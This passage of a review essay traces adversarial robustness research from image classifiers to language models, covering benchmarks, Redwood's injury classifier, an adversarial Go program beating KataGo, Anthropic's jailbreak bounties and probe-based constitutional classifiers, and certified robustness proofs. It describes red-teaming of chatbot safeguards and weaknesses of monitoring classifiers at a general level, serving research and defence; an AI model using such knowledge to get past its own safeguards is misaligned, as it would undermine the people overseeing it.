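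Carlini (2020) had expected to find that defenses had undeniably improved, but reported in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a post written alongside the paper, that they were failing in the same way as before. Some of the new defenses were just hiding gradients, despite long arguments in their papers that they were not. Carlini attributed the failures mostly to how the field worked. Testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people without a background in security. Each big conference was getting between fifty and a hundred defense papers, too many for the few reviewers who could check them. And someone who has spent six months on a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, since success would leave them with a negative result that no conference wants. Carlini did not think anyone was cheating, only that good tests take time and nobody was demanding them.

 

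According to the same post, reviewers wanted high scores against every kind of attacker, so they tended to reject modest papers that claimed protection against a weaker attacker, while papers with spectacular claims and broken defenses could get in.

### From 46% to 74%

Building attacks by hand takes expert time, so researchers also wanted an automatic test that weak defenses could not easily pass. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with no tuning. When they ran it on published defenses that used randomness, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all nine cases, by more than ten percentage points in seven of them.

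RobustBench ranks defenses mainly by their AutoAttack score. To keep the ranking reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude defenses that are random, run an optimization loop on the input, or generally have zero gradients. They also accept lower scores that others find with hand-built attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows why the exclusions matter. It describes random combinations of networks that score about 91% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, far above anything on the leaderboard, but virtually zero under adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that no automatic attack could replace one designed for the specific defense.

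The table below lists the best results by year for networks that meet the rules. The 2017 row is from Mądry and colleagues, and the rest are from RobustBench.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% (20-step PGD) |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
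| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

AutoAttack is a harsher test than 20-step PGD, so the table, if anything, understates the improvement since 2017. The share of pictures on which an attacker succeeds has roughly halved, and accuracy on unaltered pictures has also risen. This is real progress, as the measurement explanation predicts once testing is sound, but it was slow after 2020 and came largely from scale. The leading entries still use adversarial training, with bigger networks and far more pictures, many of them made by image generators.

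Sources disagree slightly on the record. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, credits MeanSparse, a 2024 method, with 75.28%, while RobustBench's own table lists the same model second, at 73.10%. Either way, the best figure is around 74 or 75%. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. New papers still follow the same rules. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, tests its defense at 8/255 and calls AutoAttack the most reliable benchmark.

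*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong for a benchmark, because a simple detector using frequency patterns in the image catches nearly all of its output. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to evade it, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2017 that detectors could do very badly against such attackers.

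### The price in ordinary accuracy

Defense papers usually compare a new robust network with earlier robust networks, so a reader can't tell what a company would give up by installing one. Bunzel filled this in for all 186 robust models on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they average 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap exists because robustness researchers use older network designs. Against an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average loss is 7.6 points. (About half of Bunzel's matches are approximate, because nobody had published the accuracy of the exact design without adversarial training.)

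The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. The accuracy gap is wider on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the most robust model scores 75.1% on unaltered pictures, compared with 96.1% for the best ordinary one, and attacks reduce the robust model's score to 44.8%. On ImageNet, where the usual limit on perturbations is only 4/255, the most robust model scores 78.8% on unaltered pictures and 62.1% under attack, while the best ordinary one scores 91.0% on unaltered pictures.

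Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis that found the trade-off inherent and a 2022 paper that argued a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The accuracy gap has narrowed over the years but has not closed. It also depends on how perturbations are limited. Under a weaker limit on the total size of the change, the most robust CIFAR-10 model is slightly more accurate than an ordinary network of similar design.

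### How much further it could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether researchers could finish the job by spending more. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data, and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect data, it reads

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

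where L is a loss that includes errors under attack, N is the number of parameters in the network and D is here the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are constants that the fit supplies. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, and what remains is E, the loss that no amount of scale removes.

The formula showed that the previous record holder had used too large a network and too little data, and correcting this produced the 73.71% in the table. But it also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate as about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. A better training method could change that estimate, but it rules out reaching human performance by scaling up the methods of 2024, even on a dataset of tiny images.

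Human accuracy was also about 90%, lower than one would expect if the perturbations were invisible. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack and showed them to three members of the research team, who got about 64% right on average. If we assume they would have got the other 7,371 right, their overall accuracy was 90.46%. When the team examined the failures, they found that the attack had sometimes changed what was in the picture. Random-looking noise rarely fools a robust network, so the attack had added traces of another animal or smudged a horse until it was unrecognizable. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid. Removing them raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%.

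Three team members are a very small sample, and the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures favors them. But anyone can look at the pictures, and they reveal a flaw that affects the whole benchmark. With perturbations of 8/255 on pictures this small, the free labels that made the research problem attractive are sometimes wrong, so part of the remaining gap to 100% comes from errors in the test.

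Networks still trail people by 17 points, even on the valid pictures. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write that after a decade of work networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, and they offer a geometric reason. They studied the pictures that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network would label "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To get a sample of these, they repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was that confident. Then they estimated how many independent directions the sample varied in.

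Real photographs of any one category vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions. The images the network classified as cats varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, and many of these images look like static to a person. A set that spreads in nearly every direction comes close to every point in the space, so any picture of a dog is very close to an image the network classifies as a cat. Using ellipsoids as a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that the average squared distance from a random picture to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set expands from a few dimensions to all of them.

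They also compared 18 networks of varying robustness. The more robust ones had lower-dimensional categories, as the theory predicts, but even the best networks' categories had a far higher dimension than real photographs do. This is a correlation, and robust training might lower the dimension as a side effect of whatever makes a network robust. But if the theory is right, defenders have been correcting small parts of a category that is almost entirely wrong, which would explain why each extra point of robust accuracy is so hard to gain.

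### Unsolved, but comparable

In a 2026 ICML paper, Rando and colleagues count even this simplified problem as largely unsolved. Two of them, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had spent years breaking the defenses. The group's assessment is right by the standard the program set for itself in 2017, since an attacker who stays within the limit still beats the best network on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures and more than half of CIFAR-100 pictures.

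The same paper also gives the best defense of the program. It argues that the simplified problem was a necessary step, and that its fixed limit on perturbation size let anyone compare two methods with a number.

The history of broken defenses supports the point about comparison. Athalye and colleagues could disprove published claims only because each paper had stated exactly what the attacker was allowed to do. They deliberately stayed within those limits, because an attack outside them would not have tested the original claim. If the rules had been vaguer, the defenses' inventors could have answered that the attacks didn't count. The comparisons were clear enough to identify one idea that worked among dozens that didn't.

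### By-products

The most solid by-product is the way researchers now test defenses. By 2020 a defense paper looked incomplete without an adaptive attack, and AutoAttack and RobustBench gave researchers a shared minimum standard. But the thirteen defenses broken that year show that researchers knew they should attack their own work and had not yet learned to do it well.

Croce and colleagues list several other uses for robust networks. One is transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another, and they cite two 2020 papers on it. They also mention networks that are easier to interpret and more stable training of image generators. These are uses in other research, and they don't say in the list how large the benefits are.

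Researchers also developed some theories of why adversarial examples exist. The best known, from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that adversarial examples are "features, not bugs". On this account, images contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't use. A network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns too, and a small perturbation is enough to alter them. If so, the network is doing what it was trained to do, and the fault lies in the training objective. This would also help explain why robust networks are less accurate, since they have to give up useful information. Salvatore and colleagues list this theory among several competing explanations and still describe the origin of adversarial examples as mysterious.

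### What the program delivered

The program partly achieved its own technical goal. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from zero to about 74% under tests that have held up reasonably well, but this is still far from "secure neural networks".

Adoption is harder to judge, because companies rarely publish how they train their classifiers. Bunzel's paper on whether to train for robustness suggests that a company might accept a two-point loss of accuracy in exchange for robustness but find a ten-point loss unusable. It doesn't name any company that has adopted or rejected such training. The accuracy figures give most companies a good reason to reject it, as the commercial explanation predicts, but nobody has shown that most companies did so for that reason.

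There is no documented case of adversarial training preventing harm from an attack on a deployed image classifier. Gilmer and colleagues had already found no convincing example of an attacker who needed to keep perturbations small, and training against perturbations within one limit gives only partial protection against those outside it. Adversarial training can also make classifiers less accurate in fog, which a self-driving car will meet far more often than altered stop signs. In a demonstration on the RobustBench page, an ordinary network classifies 74.4% of heavily fogged CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while three adversarially trained ones get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, adversarial training does help.

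The question of what would have happened without this research arises only for the testing methods, since those are what people demonstrably took up. Computer security had long assumed that the attacker knows the defense, and Carlini and Wagner brought that assumption to machine learning. Machine learning researchers would probably have learned it eventually, at the latest from the first damaging attack on a real product. They learned it earlier because small perturbations gave them a practice problem that was easy to state and easy to get wrong. Their mistakes hurt nobody, since they were working with pictures of frogs and trucks.

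## What carried over from image robustness to language models?

Image researchers had trouble finding anyone who would attack a classifier the way they assumed. Language models have real attackers, such as people who want a chatbot to help them make a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. Strict testing habits and some researchers carried over from the image work to jailbreak defense, but very few working defenses did.

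### Why text is harder

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the perturbation stays within a fixed limit and the label changes, and a computer can check both. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful output" has no definition that a computer can check this way. Early papers searched a model's reply for set phrases. Most researchers now ask a second language model to judge the reply, but these judges make mistakes too, and many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. People without expertise also struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

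The limit ε has no counterpart in text either. Image researchers needed a limit because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. A chatbot should never explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the user types, so researchers have no reason to restrict what the attacker may type.

Automatic search for attacks also works badly on language models. An attacker can adjust pixels in small steps that follow the gradient, but words have to be replaced whole, and the gradient only roughly indicates which replacement would help. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find worse failures in language models than automated methods do, whereas automated methods easily outperform people on images. This undermines adversarial training, which needs a strong attack that can run on every batch of training data,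 and people are too slow and expensive to provide one.

The measurement problems also came back. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the usual test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 out of 150, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 58%. They also ran one well-known attack on one model under several reasonable setups that differed in details such as message formatting and numerical rounding. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, a gap large enough to make a useless defense look helpful.

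### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, tried to make adversarial training work on text anyway. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the RLHF paper, suggested the project. The team was thinking of a future AI system that could cause a catastrophe with a single bad action. People might recognize such an action if they examined it closely, but they could not examine every action the system took. A classifier that needed little compute would have to check them instead, and it could never let a dangerous one through.

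Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used fan fiction as a safe stand-in. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to injure anyone. A classifier estimated the chance that it did, and if the chance was too high, the first model had to try again. Redwood wanted a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. No formula defines an injury, but people usually know one when they read it. (The rules did not count damage to skeletons or robots, and the people labeling the stories had to ask about vampires.)

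The team began with 166,210 labeled snippets and added adversarial examples in three rounds. First, contractors wrote snippets describing injuries that the classifier missed. Then GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased them. For the last round, the team built an editing tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. Contractors could click on any word to see plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The tool relied on the classifier's gradient, which was too crude to run an attack by itself but could guide a person. Contractors wrote roughly 6,000 adversarial examples in all.

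Training on these examples doubled the time a contractor needed to find a new failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the initial and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Most of that reliability came from a very strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.18% estimated chance of injury. The threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this hardly mattered because the first model could always generate another.

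After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies on the spot. The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury and let the sentence through.

In September 2022, Redwood wrote that its post announcing the results had been too upbeat given how weak they were. The team said it regretted the misleading impression and added a note to the post. It also did not think the results showed that adversarial training fails, because its own choices could have caused them.

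One of those choices, the team said, was to tell contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could. The easiest way to do that was to write vague, borderline descriptions of injuries, so the classifier never trained on blatant ones. Another was to update the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, which let them repeat any trick that worked. The team suspected much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples. The classifier may also have been too small to learn more. With an ordinary 50% cutoff, it still labeled over 99% of held-out examples from the last round harmless, though most of them described injuries.

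The team also came to doubt its choice of task. A model can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, whereas the disasters that worried Redwood, such as an AI system hacking into the computers it runs on, take skill. A bigger model would have made fewer mistakes about injuries, but the team would have learned little from that about preventing skilled misbehavior.

### Was the failure predictable?

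Anonymous critics of Redwood argued in 2023 that anyone who knew the image literature would have expected this result. Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make classifiers robust to tiny perturbations, and Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem, with no limit on the attacker. The critics thought Redwood could have saved a lot of time and money by reading more and getting advice from robustness researchers.

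Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that people can say this about any ambitious project once it has failed. People had told him that several of his most successful projects wouldn't work. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but executed the project badly, above all by taking too long to notice that its approach wasn't working. The critics then agreed that the choice of problem wasn't the mistake. Steinhardt conceded that the team's unfamiliarity with earlier research had slowed its follow-up work, which it dropped after several months.

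Earlier work on image robustness gave good reason to expect that somebody would break Redwood's classifier, but it was less useful for predicting how hard that would be. A member of the project later recalled beating a comparable text classifier from Meta by hand in about ten minutes, but needing Redwood's tool to beat Redwood's own classifier. The critics have a stronger case about the method. Mądry and colleagues had reported in 2017 that networks trained against a weak attack learn to resist only that attack. Five years later, Redwood suspected that something very similar had happened to its classifier.

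### Do bigger models resist attacks better?

If models become robust as they become more capable, robustness doesn't need its own research program. FAR.AI tested this idea on the board game Go. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how FAR.AI trained an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games. The same strategy also worked against two other strong programs, and KataGo remained vulnerable even when it searched much longer before each move.

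FAR.AI chose Go because it expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. They are built only to beat opponents, so their designers have a strong incentive to remove weaknesses. The result shows that superhuman skill doesn't guarantee robustness, at least in a system that does only one thing. For more general systems, FAR.AI relied mainly on Redwood's classifier, which is weak evidence about today's chatbots because it had only 304 million parameters. FAR.AI also acknowledged that greater capability often improves robustness. In 2023 it gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never would.

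More recent work on language models measures how much computation an attack takes as well as whether it works. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counted the arithmetic operations an attacker needs before half of a set of harmful requests succeed. It compared models from a single family, trained in the same way, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of operations rose by a factor of 20 for an attack that uses gradients, but only 2.8 for a less computationally intensive attack that doesn't. After ten tries, the gradient attack's success rate fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, while the other attack's fell from 99% to 94%.

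Most of the twentyfold rise probably comes from the compute needed to run a larger model, not from greater resistance to attack. The gradient attack has to run the target model many times, and a model with fourteen times as many parameters takes about fourteen times as much compute to run. Larger models did hold up somewhat better, but the improvement was smallest against attacks that anyone has the compute to run. The largest of these models is small by commercial standards, and the trend might change at larger sizes.

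FAR.AI was most excited about setups that still work when some of their models are vulnerable, because many plans for safe AI use one model to train or check another.

### What guards chatbots now

Anthropic's main protection against the most dangerous jailbreaks is a set of separate classifiers, so the chatbot itself does not have to be robust. The classifiers monitor the conversation and stop the reply if it seems to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules permit help with chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making a banned chemical. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computation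 needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

Before building that version, Anthropic had offered people money to break a prototype. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how 183 participants tried to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on all or most of the questions, because it would be the most useful to someone who wanted to build a weapon. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that the participants spent about 3,000 hours over two months and didn't find one. In a one-week public challenge in February 2025, 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages, and one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses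 to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000 in rewards.

Further testing exposed a weakness in the first version, which judged the user's message and the model's reply separately. Some harmful replies look harmless without the message. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. This made the system harder to beat but 50% more expensive to run. To save money, they added a cheaper first check that sends only suspicious conversations to the whole-exchange classifier.

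In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which reads the chatbot's internal activity. While the chatbot writes, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers. The probe puts these into one long list ψ and computes a score

z = W·ψ + b,

where W is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. This costs almost nothing, because the chatbot has already produced the numbers. The system averages the score over neighboring words, so that one odd word doesn't set it off. If the average is high enough, the larger classifier reads the exchange too, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations.

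Classifiers that compute a weighted sum are the easiest to fool with small, coordinated changes to their input. Anthropic responds that attackers can only choose the text they send, and that controlling the chatbot's activations through text is much harder than tricking it into a bad reply.

Testers tried to get answers to eight weapons questions from each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

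| Version | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Running cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
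| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are clear, and Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. If it were as easy to break as the version in the first row, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also guarded different chatbots, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards partway through.

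Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the rate it published in 2025 for its first generation of classifiers. Compared with the version in the first row, these refusals fell by about a third.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours. But nobody in the paid program had found one that got answers to all eight questions from the two-classifier cascade in the third row either, and outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty turns up a jailbreak therefore depends more on the participants' skill and patience than on what the best attacker could do. Successful jailbreaks can also make the chatbot less useful. Two that Cunningham and colleagues tested on an earlier model cut its score on a hard science exam from 74% to 49% and 32%.

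Other companies use similar arrangements. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a filter that needs little compute to look for dangerous topics, and runs a more compute-intensive classifier when the filter finds one.

### What the safeguards owe to the image work

Almost none of the methods come from the image program. Training against the worst perturbation within ε has no role in Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic credits the probe to its interpretability research. Rando and colleagues list training on known successful attacks among current defenses for language models, so a loose form of adversarial training survives. But nobody can say what this training guarantees, because the set of attacks it should cover is no longer defined.

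Redwood's filter seems more closely related to Anthropic's system, since it was also a separate classifier that checked a language model's output. But it got most of its reliability by rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would lose its users, and Anthropic's final version has to work while refusing only about one request in 2,000. Email providers had also been using separate classifiers to filter spam long before Redwood existed.

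The links between people are easier to document. Jared Kaplan, Jan Leike and Ethan Perez commented on drafts of Redwood's paper and later helped write the one on Anthropic's classifiers. Nicholas Carlini, who spent years breaking image defenses, now works at Anthropic, as does Javier Rando. FAR.AI has attacked versions of the classifiers at Anthropic's request. These links show that the two groups knew each other's work, but not that the classifiers would have been worse without that knowledge.

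The way Anthropic tests its defenses is the strongest evidence that work on language models owes something to image robustness research. Anthropic assumes that attackers will adapt, pays people to try to get around its defenses, and publishes what they found. When Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers typically find ways around defenses, they cite both a 2019 guide to testing robustness by Carlini and others and a computer security textbook. Paying outsiders to find flaws was already normal in computer security, so a company with real attackers and a security team would probably have tested this way even without the image research.

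Academic researchers had less pressure to test defenses against attacks designed to beat them, and many still don't. Ehghaghi and colleagues recount that in 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defenses for language models with attacks designed for each one. The original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

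## What is a proof of robustness worth?

By 2017 some researchers had decided that only proofs could end the cycle of new defenses and new attacks. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) argued that machine learning security needed guarantees against every possible attacker, like those available in data privacy, though the detector it proposed had no such guarantee. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They trained a small network to read handwritten digits and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, including attacks not yet invented, could push its error rate above 35%. That is still a high error rate for such an easy task.

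Proofs ended the arms race between attacks and defenses for the networks they cover. But those networks are much less accurate than the best undefended ones, and the proofs cover only input changes within the chosen limit.

### Carrying intervals through the network

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it. Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. A neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₁ is at the bottom of its range and x₂ at the top, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. It is highest in the opposite case, at 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. So the neuron's value stays in [1.2, 1.8], and if the network answers "cat" whenever this value is above 1, the attacker can't change the answer.

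Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a whole layer with weights W and constants b. If the layer's inputs lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Many networks then replace every negative output with zero, an operation called ReLU, and the verifier does the same to both ends of each range. At the last layer, it works out the lowest possible value of the correct label's score minus each other label's score. If all of these are above zero, it has a proof, or certificate, for that picture.

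If some of them are below zero, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges may be wider than they need to be. Suppose two neurons each copy a value x that lies in [0.9, 1.1], and a later neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always x − x = 0. But the method doesn't track that both ranges came from the same x, so it computes [0.9 − 1.1, 1.1 − 0.9] = [−0.2, 0.2]. Real networks combine the same inputs repeatedly, and the excess width grows with each layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for part of a more precise calculation, the final bounds shifted by 2.5 to 5.6 in networks with four layers, and by 750 or more in one with six.

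More precise verifiers write each neuron's bounds as formulas in the original pixel values, so that x − x cancels. If that isn't enough, they split the problem into cases according to whether a given ReLU outputs zero, and solve each separately. This eventually settles every question, but the number of cases can grow very large. Memory is also a limit, since one layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs takes about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier has stored any bounds.

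Researchers therefore train networks to be easy to verify. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) explains how this differs from adversarial training. Adversarial training uses an attack to find a bad perturbation, and the resulting loss is at most the true worst case. Interval bounds instead give a loss that is at least the true worst case. Training on the interval loss yields networks with tight bounds but makes them noticeably less accurate on ordinary images. The best current methods mix the two losses.

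### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. To classify a picture, it makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each one, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning answer on a share p of noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation smaller than

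R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a share p of a bell curve lies below you. With σ = 0.5, a network that answers "cat" on 90% of noisy copies gets a radius of 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. At 99%, the radius is about 1.16. (This simple formula assumes that all the other copies went to a single rival label. If they are spread over several, the radius can be larger.)

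The proof works by imagining the worst network that could have produced the observed votes. That network turns out to have a flat boundary between "cat" and everything else, at right angles to the attacker's perturbation δ. Moving the picture toward the boundary moves the cloud of noisy copies with it, and the share of "cat" votes falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into shares. Starting from 90% with σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.5 lowers the share to 61%, so "cat" still wins. It reaches 50% at 0.64. Any real network does at least as well as this imaginary one, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of how the network works. This is why Cohen and colleagues could apply it to networks large enough for ImageNet, which defeated the other certification methods of 2019.

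Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a typical recent setup. The network classifies 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner, then 10,000 more to produce a cautious estimate of p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If this estimate falls below one half, the classifier abstains. Each certified answer therefore takes about 10,100 runs of the network. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the cautious estimate is only about 0.9993, so at the noise level used there, σ = 0.25, the radius can't exceed 0.8.

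*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) notes that the runs are independent, so a company could spread them over as many chips as it likes, each with only enough memory to run the model. Interval methods usually need a single pass, but that pass takes far more memory. Which is more practical depends on whether the company is short of computing power or memory.

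### How much accuracy a proof costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that certified accuracy can never be higher than the same network's accuracy under attack. The network's true robustness lies between the two.

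The figures in the table come from Cohen and colleagues; *LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026); and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). "Total size", the measure of perturbations used in smoothing, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Pictures | Limit on the change | Method and year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
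|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each value | Mixed attack and interval training, 2026 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total size 36/255 | Built-in limit on sensitivity, 2021 | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total size 36/255 | Built-in limit on sensitivity, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | Total size 1.0 | Smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | Total size 1.0 | Built-in limit on sensitivity, 2026 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

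The top row uses the same limit as the main robustness leaderboard, where the best network scores 73.7% under attack. The certified network scores less than half that within the limit, and it also mislabels 43% of unaltered pictures.

A better verifier would barely raise this network's certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the pictures, so even a perfect one could certify no more than about 37%. But for a wider network tested at the smaller limit of 2/255, the verifier timed out on 14% of pictures after 1,000 seconds each, so the network's certified accuracy of 60% may be well below its true robust accuracy.

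A third approach limits the network's sensitivity by design, with each layer built so that a change of size ε in the picture can't change the layer's output by more than ε. If the winning score is far enough ahead of the others, no small perturbation can close the gap, and a single run of the network is enough to show this. Hu and colleagues scaled such a network up to two billion parameters and found that accuracy kept improving with size, although these methods had a reputation for working only on small networks. Its results on ImageNet still fall short of what smoothing achieved in 2019, but its guarantee is certain, while smoothing's has a small chance of being wrong.

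Smoothing has also improved. For perturbations of total size 2.0 on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 19% in 2019 to 24.8% in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). Methods that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, lead the ImageNet comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), but they take 9 to 12 times as long to run as the paper's own method.

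The total-size limits in the table are smaller than they look. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a change of total size 36/255 (about 0.14), spread evenly over the picture, moves each value by only about two-thirds of one brightness step. On ImageNet, where a standard input has 150,528 values, a total size of 1.0 also comes to about two-thirds of a step. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 moves every value by eight steps, for a total size of about 1.74. The 82% in the table covers a far weaker attacker than the 74% on the leaderboard, so the two can't be compared.

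Certified training was designed for proofs, but it can sometimes help ordinary defenses in a limited range of settings. De Palma and colleagues showed that, when tuned for the purpose, it can keep networks trained against a one-step attack from overfitting to that attack. On shallow networks with large perturbations, plain interval training even beat adversarial training with a ten-step attack.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

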